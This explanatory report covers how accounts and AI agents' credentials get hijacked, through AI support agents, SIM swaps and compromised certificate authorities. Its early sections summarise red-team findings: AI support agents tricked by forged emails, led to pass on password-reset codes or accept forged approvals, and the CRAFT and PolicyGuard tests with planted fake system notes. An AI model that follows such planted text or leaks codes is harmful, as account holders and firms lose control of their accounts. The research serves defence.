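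A company can write fixed rules for these users as well. For example, code could accept a selfie video that matches the account's earlier photos, or impose a week's delay while it sends warnings to the old address and phone. The assistant can explain the options, collect the video and answer questions at any hour, but it can't waive the delay. Some people will still be locked out. A business account with no photos of its owner could not use the selfie check, and neither could the kitchen firm's purchasing assistant, because it is software.

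### Weaknesses that testers found in other support agents

Ethical hackers have found similar gaps at other companies. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes work for Intigriti, which connects such hackers with businesses that pay for reports of flaws. The research earned more than $50,000 in rewards in a few weekends. The paper collects successes, so it does not show what share of support agents are vulnerable.

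In many of the cases, the weakness was in the system around the model. Some agents treated the sender shown on an email as proof of who wrote it, although that is easy to forge. Others checked one address and then acted on a different one, so the attacker passed the check and the agent opened the victim's records. Similarly, the Instagram bug allowed a true fact about the attacker's inbox to be accepted as evidence about the victim's account.

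Attackers could also get round some systems' limits on guessing one-time codes, for example by switching from the chat window to the company's automated phone line, because the two did not share a count of guesses. In one documented case, testers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a social security number, which have only 10,000 possible values.

AI support agents can also put a company's own accounts at risk, as well as those of its customers. Many firms let an AI agent read a shared support inbox, which also receives the codes that other services send when someone resets the firm's passwords. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire showed that an attacker could get an agent to pass on such a code. The kitchen firm would face the same danger if it let its purchasing assistant read the inbox registered with AWS. An attacker who manipulated the assistant could then read the reset messages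 for the account that issues the assistant's own key, and would need only the administrator's phone number or second factor to take over that account.

Requiring human approval does not necessarily solve the problem. The testers found ways to show a harmless message to the person reviewing a request while the agent read different text in the same email. In another example, a forged email exchange made it appear in the support system that a staff member had already approved a $4,200 refund. Approvals are much safer when they are recorded in a system that only approvers can write to and that the reset function can check.

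### Controlled tests of manipulated support agents

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) introduces CRAFT, a group of cooperating AI agents that plays a customer who knows a company's rules and wants to get round them. One agent plans the deception and decides which true facts the customer should leave out. In an airline example, the customer hides a change of plans, which would lead to a refusal, and claims that the flight was cancelled, hoping the support agent won't check. A model that watches only for manipulative language could miss this lie, because nothing in the conversation need look suspicious, but looking up the flight's status would expose it.

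*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a second AI model that checks whether a support agent is following the company's policy. In the tests, simulated customers claimed that a supervisor had already approved the request by phone. The researchers also planted a fake system note in the data the agent retrieves, stating that no further identity check was necessary. A second model may catch the first one's mistakes, but it also relies on text that an attacker may have written, so it is better used in addition to a fixed check than in place of one.

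*Beyond Detection* (2026) evaluates language models as defenders against scams during a conversation. In one test case, official records confirm that the person making contact is a real employee but assign the matter to a different team. The person has given their real identity but falsely claims to control the asset. A support agent that checked only whether it was dealing with a real person with a working email address would get this case wrong, as it would have in the Instagram case.

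These simulations help show which kinds of lies a support agent must withstand, but they can't show how often deployed agents grant fraudulent resets. The Instagram figures can't either, because Meta's notices don't give the total number of resets the tool handled. Without that total, nobody can compare the tool's error rate with that of a human help desk.

### Where an AI assistant may do better than a clerk

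An assistant has advantages over the hurried clerks who gave out passwords to impostors. It does not get tired, worry about an angry executive or take bribes. The company can also have the surrounding code enforce a required step on every request, whereas a clerk can skip it. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human staff and as easy to trick. Their resistance to fatigue and bribery therefore helps most when the model has little power that could be abused.

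An AI assistant's consistency also means that it repeats its mistakes. An impostor who deceives a human clerk gets one reset and has to start again with the next clerk, whereas the Instagram bug produced the same wrong result for everyone who found it, at any hour, for about six weeks.

Automated systems also keep good records. On the day it discovered the problem, Meta switched off the tool and cancelled every unused link that the faulty path had produced. Five days later, it could tell Nebraska how many accounts in the state might be affected. A company whose clerks had read out passwords over the phone would struggle to do that, although it could reconstruct a good deal if it recorded its calls, judging by the Clorox transcripts.

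A central assistant can also compare requests across accounts, which separate help desks would never do. It could detect one email address in requests for fifty accounts, or a burst of resets for very short usernames. Meta had this kind of ability elsewhere. Its March announcement described an AI system that had stopped a takeover by linking a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. The Instagram takeovers produced much the same pattern, except that the hackers disguised their location, which would have removed the first of these signals.

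Victims need a way to recover their accounts that does not depend on the assistant, because the assistant may be what failed. People who lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human. Switching off the tool on 31 May stopped the thieves, but it also meant that honest users who were locked out could no longer use it. Meta could limit that damage by keeping a small human team with its own access to account histories. Staff could then see which email address an account had before the takeover and send the reset there.

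## SIM swaps and recovery by phone number

To check that the person asking for a new password owns the account, a website often texts a code to the phone number on file. The owner's mobile carrier therefore helps decide who gets the new password.

### What a phone number proves

A SIM is a card, or its software equivalent, that identifies a phone to a mobile network. The carrier records which SIM goes with which number and sends the number's calls and texts to the phone that holds that SIM. This record links a number to a SIM much as a certificate links a name to a key. Carriers routinely change the record because customers lose phones and buy new ones. Someone who enters a texted code therefore shows only that the carrier was routing the number's messages to a phone they could read.

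A SIM swap links a phone number to another SIM on the same network, while a port-out moves the number to another carrier. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) notes that a swap typically takes no more than two hours and is often instantaneous, whereas a port-out can take several days. Customers request both for ordinary reasons. If a thief's request succeeds, the real customer's phone loses service and the thief's phone starts receiving the codes sent to that number.

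### How thieves get a number moved

Many thieves call the carrier and pose as a customer with a lost or faulty phone, so the clerk faces the same problem as a company help desk. Others pay an insider. McNamara's *Former Oregon AT&T Employee Gets Prison After SIM Swaps Drain Nearly $600,000* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge sentenced a former employee of an AT&T store in Portland, Oregon, to 16 months in prison for selling criminals access to AT&T's network. Thieves may also break into companies that work with carriers. SC Media's *4 arrested in Poland for SIM-swapping and cryptocurrency theft* (2026) describes a group accused of doing this and of hijacking email accounts to reach victims' cryptocurrency. Stricter questions for callers would not stop an insider or an intruder in the carrier's systems.

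A thief who steals a phone number can use it to get into the owner's other accounts, because some websites text a code as the second factor at login and some let users reset a forgotten password by text. If a site does both, the thief can get in with the number alone.

### The Princeton test of five carriers

Lee and colleagues at Princeton University tested US carriers by trying to take over their own numbers. In the summer of 2019 they opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten with each of five carriers, and used each account for at least a week. Research assistants then called customer service, complained of patchy reception and asked to move the number to a new SIM. They used no persuasion beyond a script. They knew only the customer's name and number, plus whatever an outsider could cause to appear in the account's records. If they couldn't answer a question, they gave a wrong answer or claimed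 to have forgotten.

The carriers moved the number in 39 of the 50 calls:

| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | What got the caller through |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | No check passed |
| US Mobile | 3 | No check passed |

Recent calls and payments are poor evidence of a caller's identity because an outsider can add to both records, for example by phoning the customer. Callers needed to pass only one check, even after failing several others. Clerks at Tracfone and US Mobile went ahead with the swap although the caller had passed none, so the carriers' software evidently didn't enforce the check. One AT&T clerk told a caller who was guessing a date whether the guesses were getting closer.

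The test covered prepaid accounts, which then made up 21% of US mobile connections. The researchers also tried one contract account at each of the three largest carriers and found tentative signs of stricter checks. Lee and colleagues' website quotes Jessica Rosenworcel, then acting chair of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), as saying in 2021 that the study showed four out of five SIM swap attempts in the country succeed. That overstates the result, because the 78% success rate applies only to staged calls about prepaid accounts. A real thief with stolen personal data and a more convincing manner might have done better on those accounts.

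The team also reviewed 145 websites that offered login codes by text. On 83 of them, the recommended or compulsory settings would let in a thief who had the number and the password. Seventeen sites allowed settings that would let in a thief with the number alone, and 13 of these recommended such settings or made them the default. Lee and colleagues told all 17 companies in January 2020, and the version of their paper published that August reported that nine had not fixed the flaw.

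### The SEC's X account and the award against T-Mobile

On 9 January 2024 fraudsters took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They posted in its chairman's name to manipulate the price of Bitcoin, according to the US Justice Department. One of them, Eric Council Jr., carried out SIM swaps for money and received a 14-month prison sentence. SecurityWeek's *Prison Sentence for Man Involved in SEC X Account Hack* reports that Council printed a fake identity card and used it in an AT&T store, where an employee transferred the number linked to the SEC's account.

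Lee and colleagues had suggested letting customers block account changes made by phone, so that any change would require a store visit. A visit makes fraud more expensive, since the SEC group had to pay someone to go, and a person in a shop is probably easier to trace than a caller. But the check still depended on one employee spotting a forged card.

In the theft that led to the T-Mobile award, a 17-year-old and an accomplice took nearly $37 million in cryptocurrency from T-Mobile customer Joseph Jones in February 2020, according to PhoneArena's *A court document T-Mobile didn't want customers to see*. Jones had protected the account with an eight-digit PIN, but a PIN protects only the routes that require it. TmoNews' *T-Mobile Ordered to Pay $33M After SIM Swap Hack* reports that the attackers apparently got around it through a weakness in T-Mobile's own systems.

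Greenberg Glusker (2025), the law firm that represented Jones, announced in March 2025 that it had won $33 million from T-Mobile in private arbitration. The decision was made in late 2023 but had been confidential. Much of the public account comes from the winning side, though SecurityWeek's *T-Mobile Coughed Up $33 Million in SIM Swap Lawsuit* reports that the carrier paid. An arbitration award doesn't bind other courts, but this one shows that a single bad swap can cost a carrier tens of millions of dollars.

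### FCC rules that carriers don't yet have to follow

The FCC adopted rules against SIM-swap fraud in November 2023 and cited the Princeton research more than 50 times. The order, FCC (2023), requires carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number and to notify them immediately of any request. The regulation, published in eCFR's *Privacy of Customer Information*, closely follows the study's findings. Carriers may not use recent payments, call records, account details or easily found biographical facts to authenticate customers. Staff who take calls may not see a customer's data until the customer has been authenticated. Commsrisk's *Delay of New US Rules to Prevent SIM Swap and Port-Out Frauds* adds that carriers must guard against dishonest staff and let customers block all SIM changes and port-outs.

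As of 4 June 2026, no carrier had to comply with the FCC's rules on SIM swap and port-out fraud. Most of the rules were due to apply from 8 July 2024, but some needed review by the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act. The review was late, and the FCC postponed all the deadlines until the review was complete. American Legal Blogger's *FCC Grants Partial Waiver of SIM Swap Port Out Fraud Compliance Deadlines* (2024) reports that the FCC did not expect approval before late November 2024. In the June 2026 text of the rules, six of the nine numbered paragraphs on SIM changes are blank, and the last of the nine postpones compliance until the FCC sets a date.

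An older FCC rule, still in force, lets a carrier send call records to a customer who has no password, but only to an "address of record" that has been on the account for at least 30 days. When an address changes, the carrier must also notify the customer somewhere other than the new address. A similar rule would have helped at Instagram, where hackers got reset links sent to addresses they had just supplied.

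Some carriers have improved without waiting for the FCC. T-Mobile told the Princeton team in January 2020 that it had stopped accepting call records as proof. In November 2026 it reported that successful SIM swaps against its customers had fallen by more than 99% since 2022 (Keverenge, 2026, *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*). *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that T-Mobile credits identity checks and two locks that let customers block SIM changes and port-outs. T-Mobile also reported a fall of more than 99% in stolen employee logins, which would close off another way to move numbers. These are T-Mobile's own figures and cover one carrier, but a change in counting alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

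### What the FBI and Cifas counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3 (2026), received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, compared with 191,561 about phishing and spoofing. The trend looks much worse in Britain, where unauthorised SIM swaps rose by 402% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) by Cifas, a fraud-prevention body with nearly 800 member organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) gives the number of cases as 4,109.

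The 402% figure makes the latest rise look steeper than it was. It implies about 820 cases in the first half of 2025. Cifas' *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025) put the total for 2024 at nearly 3,000, and Cavaglieri's article for the consumer organisation Which?, *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, cites growth of 38% in 2025. That makes about 4,100 cases in 2025, roughly 3,300 of them in the second half. Cases in early 2026 were only about a quarter higher than in those six months, so most of the jump came in late 2025.

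Britain recorded over four times as many cases in six months as the FBI did in a year, though the US has about five times as many people. Part of the gap must come from how the FBI and Cifas count cases. The FBI relies on victims who choose to complain, and some may report a cryptocurrency theft under another heading. Cifas counts cases that companies file, so its totals also rise when companies file more of the cases they see.

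Even the British figures suggest a small risk for an ordinary customer. At the 2026 pace, there would be about 8,200 cases a year among some 70 million people, a risk of about 0.01% per person. The invented 0.5% chance given earlier for the administrator's phone is more than forty times higher, and would suit someone thieves have singled out, as they did Jones.

### Phone numbers that lead to agents

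A thief who wants an agent's credentials may start with its principal's phone number. Anyone who controls both the kitchen firm's phone number and its inbox can open its AWS account. A successful SIM swap gives the thief the number and sometimes the inbox as well.

Social media accounts give attackers a similar route. Suppose the purchasing assistant advertises surplus parts on an X account registered to the administrator's number. A thief who takes over the number might get into that account and post as the assistant, much as the SEC's attackers posted as its chairman. The harm would be greater if another service accepted the X account as proof of who owns the agent, as in a recovery proposal for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

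The assistant could also have its own phone number, to call suppliers and receive login codes. On some services, control of that number is enough to log in. Lee and colleagues found seven websites that let users log in with only a texted code, and WhatsApp did the same unless the user had set up another factor.

Theft of an agent's number is harder to notice than theft of a person's. Someone whose phone goes dead will usually complain to the carrier within hours, but nobody carries the assistant's phone. The firm could have the assistant text itself every few minutes and alert the administrator if a message fails to arrive. The carrier also needs a human customer, so in practice the number belongs to whoever is named on the contract. An employee who signed up for the number and then left the firm could move it by showing a genuine identity card. If the number comes from an online phone service,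 anyone who can log in to the firm's account there can probably redirect its messages without speaking to a clerk.

A number can also pass to a stranger without fraud, because carriers give old numbers to new customers. *Security policy audits* (2022), a retrospective on the Princeton work, describes recycled numbers linked to leaked login details, which would let the new holder get past a texted second factor. A firm that retires an agent should therefore remove its number from every account before giving the number up.

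### Number locks, passkeys and dropping the phone

A number lock tells the carrier to refuse SIM changes and port-outs until the customer lifts it. It is free to set up where carriers offer it, and it protects every account that relies on the number. When the Princeton researchers asked the five carriers for extra protection on prepaid accounts in September 2019, none had any to offer. A lock adds little if a clerk can lift it for a caller who passes the usual questions, and a bribed employee may be able to override it. It also doesn't stop thieves from getting codes through a fake login page or intercepting them inside the phone network.

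Passkeys don't involve the carrier. A passkey is a private key kept on a phone, computer or security key, and a new SIM doesn't give a thief a copy of it. Some passkeys synchronise through a cloud account, however, so that account's recovery rules matter too. A passkey also gives little protection if the website still accepts a texted code as a backup. Of the sites that Lee and colleagues reviewed, ten recommended a secure method while suggesting a weak one as a fallback, eight made users register for texted codes before they could switch to something better, and seven registered users for texted codes without telling them. Users who switch to a passkey may therefore need to check that the site no longer accepts their phone number for login or recovery.

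Removing the phone number as a recovery method stops attackers from using a stolen number but makes lockouts more likely. The figures below give a rough comparison under the online marketplace's rule, which lets the firm replace the assistant's lost key by passing two of three checks (email, phone and help desk). They use the same invented probabilities as before. They also assume that a lock on the number cuts the risk of its theft from 0.5% to 0.05% a year, and that a spare hardware key has a 0.1% chance of theft and the same 4% chance of loss as the phone.

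| What happens to the phone number | Takeover in a year | Lockout in a year |
|---|---|---|
| It stays, and can also reset the email | 0.62% | 0.022% |
| It stays, with a number lock | 0.17% | 0.022% |
| It goes, so email and help desk must both agree | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| A spare hardware key replaces it | 0.12% | 0.027% |

The lock removes most of the risk and requires no change at the marketplace. Dropping the number lowers the risk slightly more but makes lockouts about 25 times more common. The spare key keeps the risk low and lockouts rare, provided the firm stores it away from the assistant's server, since one fire or burglary there could take both keys.

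The marketplace would have to accept a hardware key for recovery, though, and Amft and colleagues found no website that did. NIST discouraged texts as a login method in its 2016 draft guidelines, but a year later it only labelled them "restricted", meaning that they carry known risks.

The kitchen firm can't remove the phone number from AWS's recovery procedure, but it can lock the number at the carrier. It can also give AWS a number that isn't on the firm's website, invoices or vans, because a thief has to know which number to move.

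## Compromised certificate authorities and stolen signing keys

An intruder who can use an issuer's signing key can create credentials for every identity that the issuer vouches for, whereas an attacker who goes through a help desk or mobile carrier needs another call or bribe for each identity. The rightful holders may notice nothing, because their own credentials still work. The certificate system that protects websites has had public failures of this kind for fifteen years, so both the failures and the remedies are unusually well documented.

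### What a web certificate asserts

When the purchasing assistant connects to a supplier's website, the site presents a certificate and uses a signature to prove that it holds the matching private key. The certificate links a public key to the site's domain name, but doesn't establish that the supplier is honest or that the domain belongs to the company the kitchen firm has in mind.

A certificate authority (CA) issues web certificates. Most CAs check only that the applicant controls the domain. The CA picks a random value and asks the applicant to publish it on the website or in the domain's records in the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that translates domain names into network addresses. Anyone who can publish the value gets the certificate. A site that loses its key recovers by enrolling again through the same check.

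Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trusted CAs, called a root store. A CA usually locks away the root key that appears on this list and uses it only to certify intermediate keys, which sign website certificates. The browser accepts a site if it can follow the signatures from the site's certificate up to any root on its list. A small Dutch CA can therefore issue a certificate for google.com that browsers accept just as they would one from the CA that Google uses.

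The earlier formula for takeover applies here, with CAs in place of recovery routes. Suppose, for illustration, that a browser trusts 60 CAs that fail independently, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a failure that lets an attacker get a certificate for any site. The chance that at least one fails in a year is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or about 5.8%. If a site owner switches to a perfect CA, the chance falls only to about 5.7%, because attackers can still use the other 59.

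A forged certificate is useless unless the attacker can also get between the victim and the real site, for example by controlling the victim's internet provider. Otherwise, the victim connects to the real server.

### DigiNotar, an issuer that lost control

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA whose customers included the Dutch government. iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that a hacker was active in its systems from June 2011 and that the attack produced 531 fraudulent certificates. One was a wildcard certificate for google.com, which covers all of Google's subdomains. Somebody used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran, and may have read their Google passwords. *Analysis of ‘Operation Black Tulip’*, from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reports that the eavesdropping lasted two months.

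By the end of July, DigiNotar believed it had contained the intrusion, and it had not warned the public. The news came out on 28 August, when the content of the Google certificate appeared online. A Gmail user in Iran had seen a warning from Chrome, which had a short built-in list of the issuers allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar wasn't on it. Other browsers had no such list and accepted the certificate.

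Two days later, DigiNotar called in the security company Fox-IT, which published its first findings within a week in Prins (2011), *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*. According to SecurityWeek, Fox-IT found in its final report that the attacker had controlled all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers and had altered the logs, so more rogue certificates might exist. DigiNotar couldn't list every forged certificate, so it couldn't revoke them all.

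Google, Mozilla and Microsoft responded by removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities in the days after 28 August. Mozilla at first made an exception for Dutch government sites, then dropped it. The Dutch government had to replace certificates across its services, and DigiNotar's owner, VASCO, closed the company.

### Storm-0558 and Microsoft's signing key

A login provider signs tokens much as a CA signs certificates. When someone logs in to Microsoft, its servers create a token that names the user and sign it with a private key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox, so anyone with the key can forge a token for any user.

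In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group affiliated with the Chinese state, used a stolen signing key to break into mailboxes at more than 20 of Microsoft's customers, according to Duo's *CSRB*. TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack* reports that the mailboxes belonged to over 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The victims' passwords and second factors did not protect them, because the attackers never went through the login page.

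Microsoft had made the stolen key for consumer accounts, and it should not have worked on government mail. But a flaw in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, led it to accept signatures made with consumer keys for business accounts as well. With the key and the flaw together, the group could have opened any Exchange Online account.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, judged in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the attack, and it blamed the company's culture. Its most relevant finding for anyone who runs an issuer is that the stolen key dated from 2016 and Microsoft had stopped rotating such keys by hand in 2021, after a rotation contributed to a large outage. Microsoft also had no alarm for old keys that still worked. Replacing the key on schedule would have made the stolen copy useless. Microsoft probably kept postponing rotation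 because a botched one can immediately lock out millions of customers, while an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it. Microsoft could not establish how the group obtained the key. Duo notes that the operation may go back to 2021, when the group compromised a device.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its staff saw suspicious email activity on 15 June 2023, about a month after the group first got in, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. The department had paid for detailed mail logs that many customers lacked. Microsoft's login servers had no record of the forged tokens because those servers had not created them, so the traces were at the mail service, where the group used the tokens.

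### eMudhra's guessable keys

An attacker need not steal a signing key that is easy to guess. In October 2026 a researcher reported that eight intermediate keys at eMudhra, an Indian CA that the major browsers trusted, were easy to guess. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports that each private key should have been a random 384-bit number, but one was 4 and others were 56 and 115.

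eMudhra used a kind of key in which the public key is a fixed point on a curve added to itself as many times as the private key specifies. Finding the private key from the public key is impractical only when the private key is large and random. When it is 4, anyone can find it by trying 1, 2, 3 and 4. To demonstrate this, the researcher signed a short message, "We have a problem here", with all eight keys.

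eMudhra traced the error to one step of the ceremony in April 2025 at which it created the keys. The flaw lasted 18 months and got past two independent audits. That is a poor result for audits, since testing a new key against the first few thousand numbers takes a computer less than a second.

The response was much faster than in 2011. According to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*, Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC on 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that Chrome blocked the keys themselves, without a browser update. Blocking eMudhra's certificates would not have been enough, because another CA, Sectigo, had certified some of the same keys.

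Programs other than browsers, including AI agents, were slower to recover. The purchasing assistant's software probably relies on the list of CAs that came with its programming language or operating system. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) tracks the repairs for several dozen such packages, including those for Python, Node.js and Go, and some were still pending when the page went up. If the firm's server kept an old list, an attacker who could intercept its traffic could pose as a supplier and collect the assistant's login. The weak intermediates were not due to expire until April 2040. On 30 October, Cloudflare was still examining attempts to exploit the keys and how much of the internet remained exposed (*4 real?*, 2026).

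### Issuers that certify the wrong party

A CA can keep its keys safe and still give a certificate to an impostor. Domain validation relies on the CA's check reaching the right server. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach, and they mostly accept these announcements on trust. An attacker who announces a false route can receive the CA's check, answer it, and obtain a genuine certificate. Google notes that security researchers have demonstrated this weakness and tested defences with real but ethically conducted hijacks.

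Attackers can also change the DNS records that certificate authorities (CAs) check. In the autumn of 2026 they broke into the registries that keep the master records for domains ending in .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa), and altered DNS records to pass validation. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) counts 12 unauthorised certificates for Google and YouTube domains, and CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* gives a total of 32. According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), the company had no reason to think that the CAs had done anything wrong. They had run the correct checks against falsified records. The registry is thus a recovery route for a website, and the website's owner cannot inspect or easily replace it.

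Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian CA, carelessly issued twelve certificates that covered 1.1.1.1, the network address of a public DNS service run by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that Fina had no permission to do so. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 DNS Privacy Risked by Unauthorized Certificates* reports that the certificates named domains such as test1.hr, so they look like leftovers from a test.

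The danger was modest, since Windows trusted Fina but Firefox, Chrome and Safari did not. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a security blog, notes that an attacker might also have needed a BGP hijack to exploit the certificates, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited them. It is more worrying that Fina kept issuing the certificates for 18 months and that Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders.

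### Public logs, repeated checks and limits on who may issue

After DigiNotar, browser makers and others promoted Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of certificates. A CA submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to publish it. Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari reject certificates that lack these timestamps. Each log combines all its entries into a short fingerprint, and outsiders keep copies of it. An operator who deleted or changed an old entry would produce a fingerprint that no longer matched.

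The logs don't prevent a bad certificate, but they make it hard to use one secretly against a browser. To fool Chrome today, the DigiNotar attacker would have to publish the forged google.com certificate where Google could see it. In the eMudhra case, the logs contain no certificates from the weak intermediates in the 18 months before the discovery, which is good evidence that nobody used them against people with browsers that check the logs. There is no such evidence for other programs, most of which never check the logs. Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* forbids other applications to use Chrome's list of approved logs for these checks, because several broke badly when Google changed the list.

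Certificate logs also help only if someone checks them. After the registry hijacks, Google searched the logs and found other victims, including several leading brands. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Google's advice that owners monitor every domain they hold, even unused ones. A twelve-person repair firm is unlikely to do so unless it pays for a service that sends alerts.

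CAs now repeat the domain check from several places on the internet to guard against false routes. A false route announcement often reaches only some networks, so the results disagree and the CA refuses to issue the certificate. Google reports that this method worked well against the researchers' hijacks, and industry rules have required it since 15 March 2025. The method doesn't protect against a hijacked registry, which gives the same false answer everywhere.

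Domain owners can also publish a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record in DNS, which names the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain. Every CA must read it before issuing. Newer extensions let the owner name a single customer account at one CA, so an impostor using a different account can't get a certificate. Ristić reports in *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory* that CAs must support the extensions from March 2027. An attacker who controls the DNS records can also rewrite the CAA record. Google still recommends restoring a strict record after a hijack, because CAs may reuse an earlier successful check of domain control for some time, which could let the attacker keep getting certificates.

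| Remedy | Issuer broken into, or key stolen | False route | Hijacked registry | Careless issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public logs | Reveal forgeries that target browsers | Reveal the certificate | Reveal the certificate | Reveal the certificate |
| Checks from several networks | No effect | Usually prevent it | No effect | No effect |
| CAA record naming one account | No effect | Prevents it if the DNS records are still genuine | Helps only after the hijack | Prevents it if the issuer reads the record |

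Nothing in the second column prevents forgery, because a thief who has the signing key can sign without performing any checks. Once the key is stolen, the only option is to stop trusting it.

### Withdrawing trust and enrolling everyone again

Removing a CA from a root store breaks every site that uses its certificates, so browser makers have found a gentler method, which is to distrust only the CA's new certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a large American CA, from 12 November 2024. Certificates with an earlier timestamp from a public log would work until they expired. The log's timestamp matters because a dishonest CA could write a false date into a certificate but could not easily get the logs to backdate it.

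Google acted against Entrust over compliance failures rather than a break-in. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) attributes the failures to a misinterpretation of industry rules and to further errors, unrelated to security, that the company made while trying to fix the first. The case for such a seemingly harsh penalty is that outsiders can't inspect a CA's key vault, so they have to judge how it would handle a large mistake partly by how it handles small ones. They can't always rely on disclosure or audits, since DigiNotar kept quiet about its intrusion and eMudhra passed its audits. In 2025 Google took the same step against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, citing "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year".

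Whatever the reason a CA loses trust, much of the burden falls on its customers. Google told operators of sites using Entrust that they could delay the change by renewing early, but would inevitably need a certificate from another CA. eMudhra decided to leave the business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue, and promised to help its customers move. Mozilla removed the root behind eMudhra's weak keys from the list it supplies to other software, and Jackson warned that those programs would be unable to reach some servers until the servers switched. The customers had done nothing wrong and their own keys were safe, but they still had to enroll again.

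Re-enrolling thousands of customers in a hurry is risky. In early 2025 Chunghwa Telecom moved customers from one of its issuing systems to another and, according to its report on Mozilla Bugzilla, reused its old evidence that they controlled their domains. On 1 March Chrome's team asked about the surge in certificates, some of which appeared to conflict with the customers' CAA records. The company then revoked every certificate it had issued during the migration. A firm with automatic renewal can replace a revoked certificate in minutes, while one whose administrator installs certificates by hand may be offline for days.

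### Agents depend on issuers too

Several kinds of company hold the same power over AI agents. A login provider that signs tokens for its customers' agents faces the risk Microsoft faced in 2023, because a thief with its key could act as any agent at any of those customers. An agent registry, which records which public key belongs to which agent, is a risk even if it signs nothing, because an intruder who edits an entry takes over that agent's identity, as the attackers took over Google's domains in Ghana. A cloud key service stores private keys and signs on request, so an intruder who can send it requests in a customer's name gets valid signatures without ever seeing a key.

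Agents that publish their public keys on their own domains also depend on web certificates. If the marketplace fetches the purchasing assistant's key from the kitchen firm's website, an attacker who obtains a certificate for that domain and intercepts the connection can supply their own key instead. The marketplace will then treat the attacker's orders as the firm's.

The marketplace can limit the damage by restricting which issuers may vouch for each agent. If it accepts any of 60 issuers for every agent, the assistant faces the 5.8% annual risk calculated above. If it records the firm's issuer at enrollment and refuses all others, the risk falls to 0.1%. Chrome's short list protected Google's sites from DigiNotar in this way, while Exchange Online lacked an equivalent check on Microsoft's consumer key. SPIFFE builds in the limit by letting each organisation's issuer vouch only for names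 in that organisation's own domain. However, this limit can also lock the firm out. If the firm's issuer closes, as eMudhra's certificate business is doing, the marketplace has to accept a new issuer for the firm and decide whom to trust to confirm the change.

### Where the comparison with web certificates fails

The remedies for websites depend on outsiders, such as researchers who read the logs, rival CAs that report mistakes, and browser makers that can punish an issuer. A company that issues credentials to its own agents has no outsiders checking its work. It has a fair reason to keep its records private, because a public list of its agents' names would reveal a good deal about its business to competitors. But nobody outside would notice if an intruder added an agent to the list, or if some of its keys were small, easily guessed numbers.

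The company can still do some of what the logs do privately. It can record each credential it issues in a separate system that the issuer's administrators can't alter, and have its services check the credentials they receive against those records. A token with a valid signature but no matching record is almost certainly a forgery. This check would work well against Storm-0558's method, though a large provider would have to run it on an enormous number of tokens.

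Most web certificates identify servers, but an agent that calls a service is a client. Public CAs used to issue client certificates too. Ristić's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* reports that from 15 June 2026, Chrome's rules bar the CAs it trusts from issuing them. Client certificates for agents must therefore come from private issuers, which browser makers don't control.

A threat to withdraw trust is also much less credible against a large login provider than against a CA. A website can buy a certificate from another CA the same day. Microsoft's customers keep their mail, files and user lists with the company that signs their tokens, so they could hardly have left in the summer of 2023. The Board could criticise Microsoft and recommend changes, but it had far less power over the company than Google had over Entrust.

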